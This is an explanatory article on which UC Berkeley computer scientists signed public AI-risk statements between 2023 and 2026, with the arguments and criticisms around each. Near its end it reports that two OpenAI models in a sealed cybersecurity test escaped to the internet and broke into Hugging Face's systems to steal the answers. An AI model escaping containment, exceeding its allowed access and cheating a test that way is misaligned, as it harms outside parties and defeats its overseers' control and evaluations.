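# UC Berkeley faculty and the collective statements on AI risk

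## Who at Berkeley signed what

Between 2023 and 2026, several computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, put their names to public texts warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm. The earliest was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), a 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), published two months later by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the Science paper), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, laid out a programme of research and regulation in *Science* in May 2024.

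In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until stated conditions hold. In Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

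Five of the Science paper's 25 authors listed UC Berkeley as their affiliation: Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell and Anca Dragan. The paper is the only text that certainly carries all five names.

### The five researchers

Stuart Russell is the best known of them outside computer science. He wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and his research ranges from machine learning and planning to the philosophical foundations of AI. SCAI's profile, *Stuart RUSSELL* (2025), lists autonomous weapons and AI's long-term relation to humanity as his current concerns.

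*World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford's press release for the Science paper, describes Dawn Song as the most-cited researcher in AI security and privacy. Trevor Darrell works on computer vision, which aims to enable machines to interpret images. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and Abbeel has applied it to robots.

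Well before any of the public statements, three of the five had written about loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In 2017 Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published "The Off-Switch Game", a mathematical study of when a machine would let a person turn it off. The Science paper cites it.

### What a name commits a person to

The organisers of an open letter write the text, then ask people whose names will carry weight to accept or decline it as a whole. The Future of Life Institute contacted hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper two MIT students wrote for a course that spring. To find out how far the early signers agreed with the letter, the students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke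 with 21 signatories.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand weighed it up and found that the sentiment matched his own "on average". All of them still thought the letter valuable, mostly as a way to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

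The sample is small and skewed. About a quarter of those approached replied, and the students wrote to extra MIT signatories because they expected them to answer. The interviews therefore cannot establish what share of signers held such reservations, but they do show that a person could sign the letter while rejecting its central request. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which organised the letter, acknowledged in a set of answers to common questions that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent – that's OK".

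The extinction statement leaves less to disagree with because it is a single 22-word sentence with no probability, date or policy. Someone who signs it accepts a ranking of priorities but nothing about how to act on it, so the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign alongside academics who wanted those companies strictly regulated. Vardi and Rosman signed it too. Vardi's signature on the statement is probably better evidence of his beliefs than his signature on a letter he mostly disputed.

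The Superintelligence Statement is also short, but it calls for a prohibition. Russell signed it and said in a comment printed by The Daily Beast that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Signers of Pacing the Frontier could also attach comments. In a long one, Song called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that society may never need, but supported preparing the means for it in advance. Both comments narrow what the signatures alone would suggest, so citing the names without them could misrepresent the signers' positions.

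Coauthoring a paper is a larger commitment than signing an open letter. The Science paper is a consensus paper, in which the authors state what they agree on instead of reporting a new experiment. Scientific publishing usually requires every author to approve the final text and answer for it, so a coauthor cannot easily say later that they agreed only with the general sentiment. Authors also disclose their outside interests, which signers of an open letter do not. The paper is also long enough to include specific recommendations, on matters such as research budgets and legal liability, that the 25 coauthors had to agree on.

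A consensus text includes only what all its authors could accept, and an individual author may want more. In the University of Oxford release, Russell stressed that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and said it was "utterly reckless" to raise the capabilities of AI before anyone understands how to make it safe. Song, in the same release, called rapid AI progress "the biggest opportunity and at the same time the biggest risk for mankind" and asked for dedicated resources for safety. The two positions are compatible, but the other four Berkeley authors did not sign Russell's language.

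The university itself did not endorse these texts. The extinction statement lists its signers as individuals with job titles, and the Science paper gives "UC Berkeley" as an author's address, neither of which is an endorsement by the university. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed Pacing the Frontier in its own name, in a message that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

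### The signatures

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Science paper (May 2024) | Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Coauthor | Signed | Absent |
| Dawn Song | Unconfirmed | Signed | Coauthor | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Pieter Abbeel | Unconfirmed | Absent | Coauthor | Unconfirmed | Absent |
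| Trevor Darrell | Unconfirmed | Absent | Coauthor | Unconfirmed | Absent |
| Anca Dragan | Unconfirmed | Signed | Coauthor | Unconfirmed | Signed |

Faculty marked "unconfirmed" may still have signed. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures and the Superintelligence Statement more than 134,000, and the organisers named only the most prominent signatories in their announcements. They named Russell for both, and the Future of Life Institute listed him in its newsletter among the scientists behind the Superintelligence Statement.

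The early list of signers of the pause letter was unreliable, because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters or opponents added false names. Russell appears in a partial copy of the list in the e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023), dated 29 March, two days before the institute announced that it had improved its checks. That copy alone would be weak evidence, but Russell has since explained the letter in public as one of its signers, in remarks that Sharma (2025) quotes. He said that governments move slowly and that a pause would let regulation catch up.

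The evidence is firmer for the extinction statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. Song, Dragan and Russell all appear near the top of the list. Abbeel and Darrell are missing from the several hundred names on the long version of the page. That version ended in a button for loading more names, so either could appear further down, but the page listed well-known AI researchers early, where both men would belong.

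Abbeel and Darrell appear on fewer of the lists than Russell does, but the one text they signed, the Science paper, is the most detailed of the five. The paper, which they coauthored a year after the extinction statement, warns that unchecked AI advancement could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and cites that statement as its first reference. Their absence from the other lists doesn't imply that they doubt the danger, since people leave statements unsigned for many reasons, including never having received the email.

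Five Berkeley faculty members from outside this group also signed the extinction statement: Jacob Steinhardt, then an assistant professor of computer science; Will Fithian, a statistician; Brent Mishler, whose entry gives only the title of distinguished professor; Juliana Schroeder, who studies management and organisations; and Christopher McKee, an emeritus professor of physics and astronomy. With Song, Dragan and Russell, that makes eight current or retired Berkeley professors, half of them computer scientists. Song and Steinhardt had coauthored a 2020 paper on the robustness of AI systems with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the statement's organiser, the Center for AI Safety. Andrew Critch, a researcher, and Brian Christian, an author, also signed with Berkeley affiliations but no professorial titles.

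The organisers of Pacing the Frontier invited employees of AI companies. Russell's absence follows from that rule and is not evidence of his views. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from 28 July 2026, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Dragan is ninth and Song eleventh. Abbeel works for Amazon and could presumably have signed, because another Amazon employee did, but he is not among the named signers, and none of the anonymous ones gave Amazon as an employer. The list kept growing, though, and Willison later put it at 1,324 people.

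### Where the five work now

Three of the five researchers have taken senior posts at large technology companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time).

Dragan went first. She signed the extinction statement as an associate professor at Berkeley, and by the time the Science paper appeared she held an appointment at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Her entry on Pacing the Frontier gives her title as vice-president for AI safety and alignment at Google. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

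In a December 2025 memo to employees, which Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research, the team that builds the company's base model. Abbeel was also to continue his work with Amazon's robotics group.

Song joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2026 with Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, her cofounders at the security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Meta wanted them to strengthen the security of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. A month later, Song signed Pacing the Frontier as vice-president for AI research at Meta.

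Russell still held an endowed chair in engineering at Berkeley in April 2025. Darrell gave Berkeley as his affiliation in the 2024 paper. It is less clear whether Song, Abbeel and Dragan have kept their professorships, since academics who join a company often go on leave or work part-time. Neither Jassy's memo nor the Axios report mentions Berkeley, and Song and Dragan gave only their company titles on Pacing the Frontier.

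Most of the company ties that authors declared in the Science paper were of a different kind. Song was president of Oasis Labs, a privacy technology company. Darrell had cofounded Prompt AI. Abbeel had cofounded the robotics company Covariant and was an investment partner at the venture firm AIX Ventures. Dragan declared her post at Google DeepMind and noted that she had joined after the manuscript was written. The declaration has no entry for Russell.

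The dates matter to anyone using these names as evidence. None of the Berkeley authors worked for one of the largest AI developers when they wrote the 2024 text arguing for binding rules on those companies, so it would be wrong to dismiss their part in it as company lobbying or to present it as testimony from inside the industry. By July 2026, Song and Dragan were speaking from inside the industry when they signed Pacing the Frontier, as executives of companies that a slowdown would affect. Abbeel's position is the most awkward of the three because his job is to make Amazon's models more capable. This does not breach anything he signed, because he and his coauthors asked governments to regulate frontier developers and asked those developers to spend far more on safety, but did not ask researchers to stay away from those companies.

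## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute dated the pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. A week later Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. A printable copy the institute made that day lists Russell second among the prominent signatories, after the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three others on that list gave a Berkeley affiliation: Chi-yuen Wang, an emeritus professor; Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI; and Andrew Critch, a researcher.

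### The argument

The letter argues that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence could do profound harm to society, and that their development needs careful planning it wasn't getting. It describes AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It says that decisions such as whether to automate fulfilling jobs or develop machines that might replace people should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It proposes a rule, printed in bold, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter argues that nobody had grounds for that confidence in March 2023, so it calls on every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

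OpenAI had already conceded part of this in a statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task). It wrote that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The Future of Life Institute quoted the passage and wrote that it agreed and that "that point is now."

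During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols would have to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and every key developer had to take part. If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

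Six months was a minimum, and the drafters did not say what would end the pause. Staff at the Future of Life Institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that setting up the new rules and institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they hoped a pause would help create the political will to finish the work.

### Russell's reasons

It is unclear how much Russell contributed to the text. The institute said its staff wrote it in consultation with experts including Bengio and Russell, while Russell told CNN (2023) two months later that he "wasn't involved in writing" it. Both accounts can be true if he only commented on a draft.

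Stuart Russell defended the letter on a World Economic Forum podcast in 2023, complaining that people had misread it as a ban on AI research when its purpose was to let regulation catch up. In Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), he similarly said that he did not want to stop the AI revolution, only to control AI that might exceed human capabilities.

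Russell was worried by how little anyone understood the systems. A large language model is a circuit with roughly a trillion adjustable connections. Developers tune these connections until the model predicts the next word of a text well, then use human feedback to discourage bad answers. Russell compared this second step to saying "bad dog" and hoping the dog improves. Neither step shows developers how the model works inside. Because the training text comes from people who write in pursuit of goals, Russell thought it reasonable to assume that the models acquire goals too, but nobody could check. He was not too concerned that GPT-4 itself would escape control, since models at the time seemed poor at long-term planning. He saw misuse as the nearer danger, such as someone producing a million pieces of disinformation "before lunch", each tailored to one reader.

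Russell often compared AI with aircraft. He said in Business Today's *'We do not understand how these systems work'* that if a company cannot build an aeroplane that stays in the sky, "you don't get to put passengers on it". Passengers trust aeroplanes because governments regulate their design and the training of pilots. He told CNN that engineers can still make aeroplanes "as fast as you want" if they are safe, and that he likewise wanted AI to be controllable but did not want to cap its intelligence. He expected the major countries to create agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration, and to coordinate them so that developers could not all move to the most lenient country. Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that Russell asked a London festival audience that September whether they would board a plane that no one had tested.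 He added that "even sandwiches" were much more regulated than AI.

The aircraft comparison supports testing before release better than it supports the letter. Aircraft makers build and fly prototypes before they carry passengers, but the institute asked companies not to train the next model at all. Russell tended to blur this difference. In Business Today he described the request as a halt on "deployment", and on the podcast as a pause on "development and release". Another of his comparisons fits the letter better. He said that building AI more capable than people without knowing how to control it would be like generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions. There the danger comes from running the machine, whether or not anyone sells it, so a test after training could come too late.

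Testing also depends on understanding how a system works, as engineers understand why an aeroplane flies and what would make it crash. Russell told CNN that because nobody knows how large language models work, he saw no way to show that they or their descendants are safe. Taken strictly, this means that no large language model could pass a safety test, and a pause that required proof of safety would last until researchers learned to explain these models or switched to another kind of AI. Russell may have accepted that, since he told Business Today that "six months is not enough" and wanted to rebuild AI so that machines start out not knowing what people want and have to learn it.

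### Objections and replies

Some signers doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, signed on the first day but told Murray (2023) that he was unsure a real pause could work worldwide. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute answered that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every training run above a set amount. That definition is workable, but someone still has to check what companies are running in their data centres. A pause in March 2023 would have rested largely on trust, because the tracking system needed for those checks was one of the things the drafters wanted developers and policymakers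 to create.

Both the institute and Russell replied that scientists had managed something similar before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering, and Russell said the resulting restrictions had largely held. He also cited a less encouraging lesson that Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later drew from the conference, which was that once commercial interests dominate the conversation about a new technology, it is too late to regulate it. By 2023, some of the world's largest companies were competing to sell language models.

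Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while other companies caught up, including many whose employees had signed the letter. Musk's signature looked more self-interested in July, when he launched his own AI company, xAI. Others worried about rival countries. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, told the London festival that too much regulation could leave the country dependent on China.

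The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. Russell called the appeal to China illogical and said China had already announced stricter rules than the United States was likely to adopt. The timing argument holds only for a short pause, and the institute's staff had admitted that the work would take longer. A pause by "all key actors", as the letter put it, would meet the objection, but the drafters offered no plan for getting Chinese developers to join.

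The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major on the risks of large language models, is the letter's first reference. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that AI is already causing harm, and that the harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have",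 and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The institute replied that it too cared about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that work on present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive". It acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive. The critics were right that a pause would not remedy present harms, because stopping the next large model does nothing about a biased hiring tool already in use. Their charge of hype has held up less well, given how quickly models improved afterwards. The wider dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms grew when the extinction statement appeared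 two months later.

The false signatures were embarrassing but don't affect the letter's argument. PC Gamer, citing Vice, reported that pranksters had added names including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, before the institute tightened its checks.

### Why people signed

The signers who answered Struckman and Kupiec included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All thought AI was developing too fast, but they hoped to reach different audiences. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when competition pushed them to hurry. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement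 in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Most of these signatories did not expect a catastrophe. They talked about convincing falsehoods, phishing emails, scams using cloned voices, job losses and the low pay of workers who label training data. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, was an exception. He argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI, and he thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, signed the letter but did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

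Many of these signers, then, shared the concerns of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors.

### Whether anyone paused

No major developer announced a pause. The institute had asked companies to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, but in May 2023 Google told its developer conference that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. When the host of the World Economic Forum podcast told Russell that there had been no pause, he said this was "up for debate". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company would not be training GPT-5, and China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information. No language model can guarantee that, so some people read the rules as a ban.

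This is weak evidence. Altman was describing OpenAI's plans at the time and did not promise to stop for six months. Chinese regulators softened their rules in July, and the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot to the public in August. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down, but said it was impossible to know.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Models have now far surpassed GPT-4, as their results in mathematics show. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the institute cited in the letter, gives the model's score on the AMC 10, a contest for American school pupils, as 30 out of 150. A blank answer sheet earns 37.5. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. A limit set at GPT-4 would now cover all of these models and many cheap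 ones.

### From six months to two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed the 2023 letter with the Superintelligence Statement, which called for a "prohibition" with no fixed period. It would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The organisers' polling found that 64% agreed with this and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

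The conditions fix a weakness of the 2023 letter, since a six-month pause can run out before anyone has solved the problem. The new limit is also much higher. It applies to a kind of system nobody had built, so companies could keep improving existing products. But it is even harder to define than the limit Mitchell questioned in 2023. Computing power roughly indicates whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", but the one-sentence statement offers no way to tell when working on a better model becomes developing superintelligence. It also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

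Russell's comment that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" is hard to reconcile with its wording. The statement calls for a prohibition, which is a ban, and most people would call a ban that ends once certain conditions are met a moratorium. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

Russell's aircraft comparison helps explain his view. Governments require each new aeroplane design to pass tests before it carries passengers, and nobody calls this a ban on new aeroplanes. He saw the statement as a similar demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of what he wanted from the statement, but the text he signed goes further. An aircraft maker can get a certificate by meeting published standards, whereas no AI company can produce a scientific consensus on its own. The statement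 also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety test. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stand until the public supported building it.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell warned that the race between companies could end in human extinction. In an interview published by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he called on governments to pull the brakes. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty". He believed that the chief executives of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

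If he is right, the 2023 letter made its requests in the wrong order, because it asked companies to stop first and governments to step in only if the companies didn't. His account of what the executives privately want is hard to verify, and they would act much the same way if they simply hoped to win. Some of their employees do want outside help and signed Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the means to slow down.

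## The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made hardly any demands, so it started fewer arguments about them than the pause letter had. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day it came out.

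### What the sentence claims

The statement calls for mitigating the risk, so a signer need not believe that anyone can eliminate it. "A global priority" is also weaker than "the top priority". The word "alongside" commits signers to the most, because it puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear weapons, for which governments already have budgets, treaties and permanent agencies. AI had no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, though OpenAI's leaders had proposed one the week before the statement.

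The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war only as a priority, not in likelihood or destructiveness. Even so, some people who knew the other two dangers well objected to the comparison. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), called the claim "BS" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were "real, existing risks". She had a point about evidence, since pandemics have happened many times and two atomic bombs have destroyed cities, whereas the case for extinction from AI rests on argument and forecasts.

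The usual answer is that a priority depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still sign in good faith. But that figure is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, and the statement doesn't give a probability.

The statement also gives no date, cause or remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signers did not describe the risks or name anyone responsible for dealing with them. The wording could cover both a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help and a system that escapes its developers' control. The Center for AI Safety had a longer account of what it feared, but this was not in the text people signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from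 new technology* (2023) counted eight categories of risk in that account, including personalised disinformation and people becoming completely dependent on machines.

The organisers left it out on purpose. They wrote in a short preamble that experts found it hard to voice their worst concerns, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared them. Common knowledge requires more than many people privately holding a view. Each of them must also know that the others hold it, so the list of names mattered more for this purpose than the sentence.

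### Why company heads signed

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He kept it short to unite people who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and it then spread through the large AI companies.

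Few people at those companies had signed the pause letter. If Sam Altman had signed it as head of OpenAI, he would have been calling on his own company to stop training its next model. The extinction statement committed him to nothing beyond what he had already offered. Two weeks earlier he had told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed government intervention, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models.

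The signatories agreed on the sentence but not on how to regulate AI. DW reported that Altman had recently threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe because he thought the EU's planned AI law went too far, though he partly withdrew the threat. Russell, who also signed, wanted strict government regulation.

### What the Berkeley signers have said

Russell has spoken about extinction more plainly than the other two. In his comment on the Superintelligence Statement, which CBS News also printed, he wrote that the people building AI see "a significant chance" of it causing human extinction. Citing the developers' own estimates is effective against companies that resist regulation, but less so with readers who think those companies exaggerate.

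Song's language is more general. Neither her remark about mankind's biggest opportunity and biggest risk nor her comment on Pacing the Frontier mentions extinction. In the comment, she wrote about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software, an ability her group measures with tests called CyberGym and ExploitGym. She also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. She wrote, in the comment that akrolsmir copied, that many researchers think this plausible "within the next few years" and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and govern the results.

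Dragan appears to have made no public comment on either statement. Her signatures do not show how likely she thinks extinction is.

### Governments and Meta

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He had met the heads of several AI companies the week before. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he wanted people to feel reassured. His government planned to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors.

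That October, Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London. In the official text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. The transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI* shows that he also read the extinction statement aloud. He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people they did not "need to be losing sleep over" it yet. A head of government had adopted the statement within five months, though it did not commit him to any specific action.

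The White House was more guarded. When a reporter asked about the statement, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre replied, without using the word "extinction", that AI was a very powerful technology and that seizing its opportunities meant first mitigating its risks.

The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, although executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he did not join them in signing. The statement listed only people who agreed with it, so it did not measure opinion across the field.

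### The charge of marketing

Several writers suspected that self-interest lay behind such warnings. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had suggested in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. An essay in Undark applied the same reasoning to AI scientists, who have an interest in persuading the public that their work is important. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz said that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation too, which gave it a say when legislators wrote the rules. Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon, observed that the signers lobbied for risk mitigation instead of a pause while OpenAI was funding its own efforts to shape how democracies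 would steer AI.

Altman's threat to leave Europe fits Kantrowitz's suspicion quite well, but neither motive explains why most of the academics signed. Russell had no AI product to sell, and he and Dragan had been publishing on how to keep machines under human control since 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

Events in 2026 further weakened the charge of insincerity. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed Pacing the Frontier in July, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He said that the fear inside the companies was real and "not a marketing stunt", and that executives toned it down for the press. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his posts beside one by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. Hubinger put the chance that AI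 kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, whereas the 2023 statement gave no probability.

Coxon had little reason to give up his job just to advertise his employer, so his resignation shows that he believed what he said. But people can be sincere and wrong, and employees of AI companies may absorb the fear from one another. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball treats extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone lying.

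### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Critics of the pause letter had complained that future dangers were crowding out present ones, and the extinction statement was more open to this criticism because it addressed only future dangers. The essayist in Undark predicted that action on extinction would amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would require little compared with undoing AI's existing effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

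In response, Hendrycks told reporters there was no reason regulators could not also manage "urgent, ongoing harms" such as disinformation, according to STV News. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he argued that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this dispute in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate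 harms, which still worried them much more.

So the simplest version of the objection, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present, looks wrong. The experiments are less relevant to the version in Undark, which concerns where governments and donors put their limited money and effort. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it.

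### Critics on the Berkeley faculty

Some Berkeley professors think the statement rests on a mistaken picture of AI. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, wrote "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (*Science*, 2025) with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They argue that a large model is best understood as a new way for people to draw on information that others have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as an intelligent agent that might turn on its makers. Those earlier inventions also changed societies and did damage, and people responded with new norms and institutions.

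Michael Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and computer scientist, had made a different case in his 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". It opens with an ultrasound scan, at which a doctor saw white spots on the heart of Jordan's unborn child and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the figure came from a British study done years earlier on a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the spots were only noise from the newer one. Acting on the figure would have meant a test that risked killing the foetus, and he thought many other parents had received the same bad advice. He concluded that society badly needed an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, computers and human decisions. He thought excitement and fear about imitating human intelligence, a goal he considered far off, drew attention away from that work.

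Jordan wrote five years before the statement, and his estimate of how far AI had to go has not held up well. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed Pacing the Frontier, credited current AI with "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. Jordan's point about mundane failures still stands, since better models don't fix a hospital's bad data.

Gopnik's argument is harder to reconcile with what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two of the company's models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment when they found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Libraries do nothing similar, but Gopnik and her coauthors could reply that markets and bureaucracies also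 pursue targets in ways nobody intended, and that the models were pursuing a score their makers had set. The comparison would then be less reassuring than it first seems, because a social technology can still be difficult to stop.

### Pacing the Frontier

The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that he later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". One week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published Pacing the Frontier.

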